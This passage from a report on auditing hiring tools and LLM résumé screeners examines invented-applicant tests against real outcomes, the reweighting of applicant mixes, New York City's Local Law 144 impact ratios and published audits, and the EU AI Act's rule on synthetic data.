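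Each respondent saw one of five formats. The vignettes described each immigrant in a paragraph, and the conjoints listed the same attributes in a table, rather like a CV. Some respondents saw one immigrant at a time and others saw two. Most could accept or reject each immigrant, but those given the forced-choice format had to pick one of the two. The researchers also gave the forced-choice format to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

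For each format, the researchers compared 21 attribute effects with those in the real votes. The gaps below are in percentage points. The correlation is between two predictions of each real applicant's chance of rejection, one based on the survey and the other on the real votes.

| Format | Average gap | Largest gap | Correlation | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in a table | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
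| Two in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Two in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | – |
| One in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| One in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Two in a table, forced choice (students and staff) | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | – |

The small average gaps make the surveys look more accurate than they were. Most of the real effects were close to zero, so a survey in which no attribute mattered would also have missed by only 3 or 4 points on average. The correlations are more informative, and the paired table had the highest correlation too. It almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants.

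The single paragraph most resembled the real leaflet, yet none of its origin effects was distinguishable from zero. Hainmueller and colleagues think respondents paid more attention when they compared two people. The last column supports this, but attention probably isn't the full explanation. If the other respondents behaved the same way in both formats, a rise from 56% to 72% in the share who accepted everyone would reduce a 17-point penalty only to about 11 points.

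Boredom is not an obvious problem for software, so it is no reason to prefer pairs when auditing a language model. Pairs also have a drawback there, since Roy and colleagues found that the order of two résumés could matter more than their merit. With language models, as with people, a test can look like the real task and still give the wrong answer.

The choice of judges mattered even more than the format. Given the same task, the university sample penalised Germans by 10 points and Austrians by 8, but did not penalise Turks or Yugoslavs. A hiring audit can take the same precaution by testing the exact model and prompt that the employer uses, since company details alone changed the results in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

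Even the best format, the paired table, implied that voters would reject about 21% of applicants, when they actually rejected 37%. An auditor who relies on invented applicants should be more confident about which attributes matter than about how many applicants a screener will accept.

Hainmueller and colleagues regard this as a hard test for surveys, because more than ten years separated the votes from the survey and respondents had reason to hide their prejudices. But it was easy in another respect, because the leaflets held only a handful of facts and the researchers could copy them all. A real job application can contain hundreds.

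Hiring also carries more personal risk for the decision-maker than voting does. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* cites theory suggesting that people's stated intentions match their behaviour less closely when personal risk is high. Employers who pick the wrong person bear the consequences, so their answers about imaginary candidates could be less reliable than the Swiss voters'.

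### Giving employers a reason to answer honestly

One remedy is to give the ratings real consequences. For *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) recruited 72 employers who hire University of Pennsylvania graduates. Each employer rated 40 résumés that they knew were hypothetical, and in return received the résumés of ten real students, chosen to fit the preferences that the ratings revealed. The task took about half an hour and offered no other reward, so the employers who took part presumably wanted good matches.

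The researchers built the résumés from pieces of real students' résumés and varied the grades, work experience, skills and names at random. Employers gave each candidate two scores from 1 to 10, one for how much they would like to hire the candidate, assuming the candidate would accept, and one for how likely the candidate was to accept. A callback in a correspondence study combines these two judgements, because a firm may not pursue someone it expects to decline.

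An extra grade point, such as a 4.0 average instead of 3.0, raised employers' interest in hiring an applicant by about 2.2 points. An internship at a prestigious firm added 0.9, while a summer job as a waiter or cashier made no detectable difference. Race and gender had no clear effect on average. But employers looking for graduates in science, engineering and mathematics, of whom there were only 21, rated white women and non-white men about half a point below white men.

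Employers had less incentive to reveal their preferences about race and gender than about grades. Kessler and colleagues did not use preferences about race or gender to choose the matches, and they accept that employers may have guessed this, so an employer who preferred white men had nothing to gain by revealing it. Over 90% of the employers also said they wanted more diversity. The lack of an average gap by race or gender is therefore weaker evidence than the strong preference for good grades.

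Employers may also discriminate more when they are tired. The employers in this study took a short break after every ten résumés, and the penalty for candidates who weren't white men was larger in the second half of each block, when employers were reading faster. They also read faster in the second half of the whole task, but the penalty did not grow there. This is mixed evidence that a recruiter with a huge pile of résumés would show more bias than these employers did.

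The experiment has no link to actual hiring. The researchers acknowledge that a score out of ten isn't a step in recruitment and that employers may read hypothetical résumés less carefully than real ones. They suggest a future version could ask employers to guarantee interviews to their matches. Researchers could then compare the ratings with real decisions about the same employers' candidates.

A second attempt, at the University of Pittsburgh, failed. Employers there wanted graduates in specific subjects and immediately rejected a large share of the invented candidates because of their degree subject. This shrank all the estimated effects, because a better internship can't help a candidate the employer has already rejected.

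### How the mix of applicants changes the average

The Pittsburgh result follows from simple arithmetic. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of a pool with profile *x*, and let *τ*(*x*) be the effect of some signal on applicants with that profile. In a pool of *N* applicants, *N p*(*x*) have the profile, and together they gain or lose *N p*(*x*) *τ*(*x*). Adding this up over all profiles and dividing by *N* gives the average effect:

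Σ *p*(*x*) *τ*(*x*)

If employers rule out 60% of candidates and an internship adds one point to everyone else's score, its average effect is 0.4 points.

Measured discrimination also depends on the mix of applicants. Suppose a name lowers the selection rate by 10 percentage points for borderline candidates and by 2 for strong ones. In a pool with equal numbers of each, the average penalty is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points. In a pool where 10% are borderline and the rest are strong, it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 points. The measured bias is more than twice as large in the first pool, even though the screener treats each kind of applicant the same way in both.

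If a second pool has shares *p*\*(*x*), the difference between the two averages is

Σ [*p*\*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)] *τ*(*x*)

Both sets of shares add up to one, so the gap is zero whenever the effect is the same for every profile. An auditor therefore only has to worry about the mix if the effect varies between profiles. In the example, the shares differ by 0.4 and the effects by 8 points, which gives the gap of 3.2 points.

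When employers make yes-or-no decisions, an applicant's characteristics usually have the largest effects near the cutoff. Kessler and colleagues checked this with employers' ratings by assuming that employers would call back everyone above a given score, then repeating the calculation for each possible score. A prestigious internship helped at every cutoff, but much more in the middle of the range than at the ends. Employers also preferred students from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, except at cutoffs of 9 and 10. A correspondence study would probably have missed this preference if employers had set a very high bar for callbacks.

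Real vacancies also attract people with no chance. If 80% of a pool are in that position and lose nothing, 10% are borderline and lose 10 points, and 10% are strong and lose 2, the average penalty falls to 1.2 points. Because this figure doesn't show the much larger loss for borderline applicants, auditors should publish the effect for each kind of applicant next to the average, just as they should report prevalence next to measures of accuracy.

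### Reweighting to a realistic mix

*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) studied this problem in surveys about politicians. Its review of political science articles from 2014 to 2018 found that 88% of those using conjoint experiments made all values of each attribute equally likely.

In one of those experiments, 1,583 people chose between invented candidates, and the researchers found almost no effect of gender in races for Congress (−0.09 percentage points for women). But two-thirds of the invented Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, while only three of the 296 real Republicans in the Congress that the researchers used for comparison were. When de la Cuesta and colleagues averaged over profiles like those of real legislators, Republican women were at a disadvantage and Democratic women had an advantage. The new mix of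 profiles made little difference for presidential candidates, because the effect of gender hardly depended on their other attributes.

The simplest solution is to invent the profiles in realistic proportions from the start. If the experiment is already over, the researcher can estimate the effect for each kind of profile, then average the effects, weighting each by that kind's share among real applicants. An auditor with the evenly mixed pool above would weight the effects of 10 and 2 points by 10% and 90% and get the correct 2.8 points. With many attributes, there are too many combinations to estimate separately, so de la Cuesta and colleagues fit a model in which the effect of each attribute can depend on each of the others, but not on combinations of them.

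Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If individual results are equally noisy, a weighted sample is worth about

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

unweighted applicants, where *w* is each applicant's weight. With 500 borderline candidates weighted at 0.2 and 500 strong ones at 1.8, the 1,000 are worth about 610. Going the other way, from 10% borderline to an even mix, they are worth only 360. It is cheaper to get the mix right in advance, and an auditor who expects to apply the results to several employers should include plenty of every kind of applicant.

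Some problems are beyond the reach of any weights:

- The pool may lack a kind of applicant altogether. FINDHR's filter removed many people with unusual careers, and no weight can bring back the effect on them.
- The effect may depend on something that the test never varied, such as how messy the résumés are.
- The real mix may be unknown. Suppose an employer knows that 40% of applicants have a degree and 30% have five years' experience, but not how many have both. The share with both could be anything from 0% to 30%. If a name costs 10 points only to people with both, the average penalty could be anything from 0 to 3 points. De la Cuesta and colleagues show that the separate percentages are enough if no effect depends on two other attributes jointly, as it does here, and they provide a way to test for this.
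- The judges may be the wrong ones. Giving the Zurich students a more realistic set of immigrants would not have made them vote like the people who took part in the referendums.

Even de la Cuesta and colleagues, who wanted a comparison with everyone who runs for Congress, could find data on many attributes only for the winners. An auditor who has data only on the people a firm hired, not on everyone who applied, has the same problem.

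### What real outcomes cost

Doubts about invented applicants are a reason to consider using records of real decisions instead. RecruitBench, the Stanford project with 1,594 pairs of résumés and jobs, allows a direct comparison between the two because Sood also tested the same four methods on 26 invented cases. Each method gave GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, different background information. The figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

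| Information given to the model | Real candidates | Invented candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé and job only | 0.620 | 0.954 |
| Plus similar candidates accepted earlier | 0.630 | 0.938 |
| Plus a persona based on the hiring manager | 0.660 | 0.974 |
| Plus both | 0.685 | 0.980 |

The scores on invented candidates were about 0.3 higher, so an employer relying on them would have greatly overestimated how well the model predicts interviews. The order of the methods is similar in both columns, but this is weak evidence that rankings carry over. The published figures imply that nine invented candidates were suitable and 17 were not, which allows 153 comparisons between a suitable candidate and an unsuitable one. The difference between 0.938 and 0.954 amounts to two or three of those comparisons. On the 470 real pairs set aside for testing, each AUC has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so the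 first two methods are indistinguishable there as well.

The two columns also measure different things. The invented cases include perfect matches, people who lack a hard requirement and résumés stuffed with keywords, and Sood set their expected scores by rule. The real candidates had already satisfied a professional recruiter, and their label is whether the employer took them to interview. Employers took 31% of them to interview overall, but the rate ranged from 12% to 53% across the 18 jobs, evidently because some employers were much choosier than others or got better candidates.

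Besides making the task harder, prior screening can make weak résumés predict success. Suppose half of all candidates have a strong résumé, half impress the recruiter on the phone, and the two are unrelated. The recruiter forwards anyone with at least one of these strengths, so 75 of every 100 candidates go forward. Of those 75, 50 have strong résumés, and half of them impressed the recruiter. The other 25 have weak résumés, and all of them impressed the recruiter. If the employer interviews whoever impressed the recruiter, a forwarded candidate with a weak résumé is more likely to get an interview than one with a strong résumé. A screener trained or tested on these records would look best if it preferred weak résumés. That preference would work badly in the full pool, where half the candidates with weak résumés have neither strength.

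Real records are still useful for checking shortcuts. Ranking candidates by résumé length gave an AUC of 0.467 on RecruitBench, slightly worse than guessing, but put all the top candidates first in the AcademicTransfer pool.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, but its researchers all work for Eightfold, the company that makes Match Score, one of the models tested. The study used roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Candidates counted as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. Match Score, which was made for hiring, had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for nine general language models, which are now old.

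The study sensibly removed names and contact details, gave every model the same résumé text, and trained Match Score only on data from before the test period. But Match Score was trained on past hiring decisions, and the test measured how well it predicted later ones, including any biased ones. The language models had no such training. The result is good evidence that Match Score predicts what recruiters do, but much weaker evidence that it finds better workers.

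The study also compared how often each model scored members of different groups at or above the model's median score. For race, the lowest group's rate divided by the highest group's was 0.957 for Match Score and at most 0.809 for the language models. For gender, GPT-4o was closer to parity than Match Score, at 0.997 against 0.933. Unlike matched pairs, these ratios can't show whether a gap comes from a biased model or a real difference in qualifications.

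The older models in Anzenberg and colleagues' study scored 0.74 or more, while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.62 on RecruitBench with the same kind of information. The two evaluations used different applicant pools and definitions of success, and these differences seem to matter more than the choice of model, since GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be worse at reading résumés than the older models. A score on real outcomes therefore also needs checking before anyone applies it to another employer.

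An employer's files are probably most useful to an auditor for estimating *p*(*x*), the mix of applicants. This requires only the applications, so it doesn't matter who got hired or whether past recruiters were fair. The auditor can estimate *τ*(*x*) by changing names on invented or real applications of each kind, then combine it with *p*(*x*). The result holds only while the same kinds of people keep applying, so the auditor should recalculate it when the employer changes the advert or starts recruiting somewhere new.

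## Invented applicants in legally required bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bans employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor must normally use records of real applicants, but may use other data if those records are insufficient.

### The impact ratio

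The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines a group's impact ratio as its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In one of its examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.979.

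The auditor does the same for seven racial and ethnic groups and for the 14 combinations of those groups with sex. The ratio is unreliable for small groups. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

For a tool that gives scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers would use the median as their cutoff. Suppose women's scores average 0.2 standard deviations below men's. About 54% of men and 46% of women then score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, it interviews about 12% of the men and 8% of the women, a ratio of 0.70.

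The law sets no pass mark. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, states that the law does not require any action based on an audit's results, although other laws still ban discrimination. Many people compare the ratio with 0.8, the "four-fifths rule" from US federal guidelines of 1978. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, note that this was only a rule of thumb and that courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. The rule is also harder for selective employers to meet. Hiring 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the test, while hiring 90% and 73% passes.

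### When other data may replace real applicants

The rule calls records from a tool's actual use "historical data" and everything else "test data", which includes invented applicants. An employer may rely on test data only if there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP gives three examples:

- An employer that has never used the tool may rely on test data, or on other employers' records.
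- An employment agency with only six months of records may rely on test data, or add its records to those of other users.
- An employer with three years of records, enough for a significant result, may not use test data.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the number of applicants in each group, the rates, the ratios and the source of the data. If the audit used test data, the summary must also explain why historical data wasn't used and how the test data was generated and obtained.

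These conditions give the auditor a lot of discretion. DCWP has set no requirements for test data and no threshold for statistical significance. Auditors need much more data when an employer is more selective. For an 80% chance of detecting an impact ratio of 0.8, an auditor needs about 390 people in each group if the tool selects half of the better-treated group, but about 3,200 if it selects a tenth. Few employers have that many applicants in all 14 combinations of race and sex, so an auditor could often argue that there are too few records.

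Employers that don't ask applicants about race or sex may also end up using test data, however many applications they receive, because the city doesn't let auditors infer a real applicant's race or sex. Invented applicants come with this information already recorded.

### What employers published

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for every audit that employers and vendors had published under the law by early November 2024. The city keeps no public register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the result for one tool and one kind of job as one audit. Of these reports, 75% used historical data and 16% (seven reports) used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the other 9% used, even though the rule requires employers to explain their data.

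Some of the test data could not have revealed bias in any tool. In at least one audit, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. With random scores, the impact ratios depend only on the size of the groups. The lowest ratio will be about 0.95 if each of the 14 combinations has 5,000 people, but about 0.6, well below four-fifths, if each has 50. In another case, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

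A reader could easily miss such problems. Gerchick and colleagues describe one audit, based only on test data, whose results appeared on a dashboard with every item coloured green for "clear".

In the rule's second example, test data is a stopgap until an employer has enough records. The researchers found 2024 versions of 13 of the 2023 reports, and almost all used the same type of data as before. This doesn't suggest that employers switch to real data as they collect more of it, but seven test-data reports are too few to rule that out.

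Historical data also had serious problems. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Suppose an audit has 100 applicants known to belong to a group, of whom the tool selected 45, and 50 applicants of unknown group. If all 50 belong to this group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 30% (45/150) to 63% (95/150), depending on how many of them the tool selected. If the most selected group has a rate of 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.60 to 1.27.

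When Gerchick and colleagues put all the missing people in one group at a time, which is the worst case, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. So replacing test data with real records would not by itself make these audits reliable.

### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline,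 and 75% never reached the department that enforces the law. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

Enforcement may now become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a new research division. Levine has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. WilmerHale advises companies to comment on new rules, but those rules concern hidden fees and chatbots, so stricter enforcement would still leave auditors free to choose their own test data.

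### FairNow's template résumés

FairNow, a company that sells bias testing, submitted a description of its method for auditing with invented applicants to a public catalogue of AI tools run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to OECD's *FairNow*, the company writes template résumés for a wide range of jobs, specialisms and levels of seniority. It then makes versions of each template by adding details that suggest a particular race and gender, leaving everything related to the applicant's ability unchanged. The audited tool scores all the versions, and FairNow attributes any difference in scores to the added details.

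These are matched pairs, so the method can give good evidence that a tool reacts to signs of race or gender, as long as the added details don't also suggest different levels of merit. FairNow has used the same method to test a recruitment company's software for bias by disability and gender identity, which the city's law doesn't cover. The catalogue entry has no sample size or results, but it notes that the résumés may lack the nuance and variety of real applications and may not keep up with changes in who applies.

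An impact ratio from these résumés means something different from the same figure for real applicants. Suppose a tool rejects everyone with a career break and accepts everyone else. If 30% of the real women who apply and 10% of the men have had a career break, the impact ratio for women is 70/90, or 0.78. In FairNow's design, the man's and the woman's versions of each template either both have a career break or both lack one, so the ratio is exactly 1.

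When a tool reacts to the details, the ratio, like the gap in acceptance rates, depends on how strong the templates are. If a tool adds 0.2 standard deviations to one group's scores, the ratio is about 0.72 when the tool accepts 10% of the other group's versions and about 0.98 when it accepts 95%.

### Whoever designs the pool largely sets the ratio

An auditor who doesn't give every group the same qualifications has to decide how the groups' qualifications should differ. A group's selection rate is an average over its mix of profiles, as in the formula for reweighting a pool, and the designer of an invented pool chooses each group's mix.

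Suppose a fair tool accepts 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones in both group A and group B. A biased tool uses the same rates for group A but accepts only 70% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones from group B. The table shows B's selection rate divided by A's for each tool in three invented applicant pools.

| Share of strong applicants in A and B | Fair tool | Biased tool |
|---|---|---|
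| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 50% and 30% | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 50% and 70% | 1.24 | 1.04 |

In the second pool, the fair tool's ratio falls below four-fifths. In the third, the biased tool appears to slightly favour the group it penalises. The same would happen with real applicants, but their mix would reflect who applied, and the ratio would at least describe what happened to them.

Raghavan and Kim warn that a company can exploit this by adding qualified members of a group to its dataset until the tool passes. For example, if group B has 100 people in the second pool, the fair tool accepts 38. Adding five strong applicants would raise that to 42 out of 105, or 40%, and bring the ratio to 0.80. A summary that met all the city's disclosure rules might not reveal this, because the rules require disclosing the number of applicants in each group but not their qualifications.

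Choosing a realistic mix is hard even for an honest auditor. Raghavan and Kim point out that a tool may select groups equally in New York but not in Atlanta or Phoenix, and that the New York result may change within a few years. Sometimes it isn't clear who counts as an applicant. They give the example of software that searches the profiles on a job platform and recommends the ten best matches to a recruiter. Nobody has applied, so the pool could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or only qualified people.

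The choice of pool can reverse the result. Suppose four of the ten recommended people are women. If the pool is all 10,000 people on the platform, half of them women, the impact ratio for women is 0.67. If it is the platform's 1,000 software engineers, of whom 250 are women, the women's selection rate is twice the men's. New York's law avoids this problem because it doesn't apply to tools that search for people who haven't applied. An auditor who invents a pool must make a similar choice about how many unsuitable people to include and which groups they belong to.

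Publishing separate results for each kind of applicant would also help here, because the biased tool's ten-point penalty would then be visible in all three pools.

### Joining separate datasets

An auditor can also take the mix of applicants from real data, even when no single dataset contains everything needed. *Beyond Internal Data*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, proposes combining separate datasets into complete synthetic data that includes demographic information. An employer might have applicants' occupations, skills and career histories but not their sex, while a census has sex and occupation but no career histories. In a simple version, the auditor uses the census to find the share of women in each occupation, then assigns a sex to each synthetic applicant in those proportions.

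This works only if the facts shared by both datasets account for the link between group and qualifications. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants, all accountants, and 50 of them have had a career break. Half of all accountants are women, so the joined data would assign 25 of the career breaks to women. If women actually had 40 of the 50, a tool that rejects everyone with a career break would accept 20% of the women and 80% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.25. In the joined data, it would accept half of each group, a ratio of 1. Adding shared facts such as age or number of children would reduce the error if they help predict who has had a break.

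The researchers compared their synthetic data with real data and report that fairness measures calculated on the two were consistent. That is encouraging, but the check requires a complete real dataset. An employer without demographic records can't run it on its own applicants, so it would have to trust that the datasets it joins are linked in the same way.

It's also unclear how New York would treat joined data. The city bans auditors from inferring the race or sex of real applicants but sets no requirements for test data. A synthetic applicant whose sex is drawn from census figures resembles both inferred data and test data. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* avoids this difficulty by starting from complete real records. The auditor makes a synthetic copy as soon as the records arrive and then discards the originals. This protects applicants'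 privacy, but it doesn't help an employer that never recorded their race or sex.

### The European Union's condition

New York requires real records and allows invented ones when the real ones fall short, but the EU's AI Act requires providers to consider synthetic data before they use sensitive real data to correct bias. Article 10(5) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include most recruitment software. In exceptional cases, they may use specially protected personal data, such as ethnicity, health or sexual orientation, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", can't do this effectively, and the provider must record why.

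The article allows sensitive data to be used only if synthetic data fails, so it doesn't recommend synthetic data or treat it as good enough for an audit. The condition doesn't cover data on sex or age, which EU law doesn't class as specially protected.

Under the 2024 text, the article would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and moving this provision to a new Article 4a with a wider scope. Providers can find the wording and date now in force in the consolidated Act.

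Under the 2024 wording, the limits of invented applicants could help a provider meet the condition. Template résumés can't show whether a tool's other criteria exclude more real applicants from one ethnic group than from another, and the FINDHR dataset has no disabled applicants. A provider that needed to measure either kind of bias could reasonably argue that synthetic data wasn't enough.
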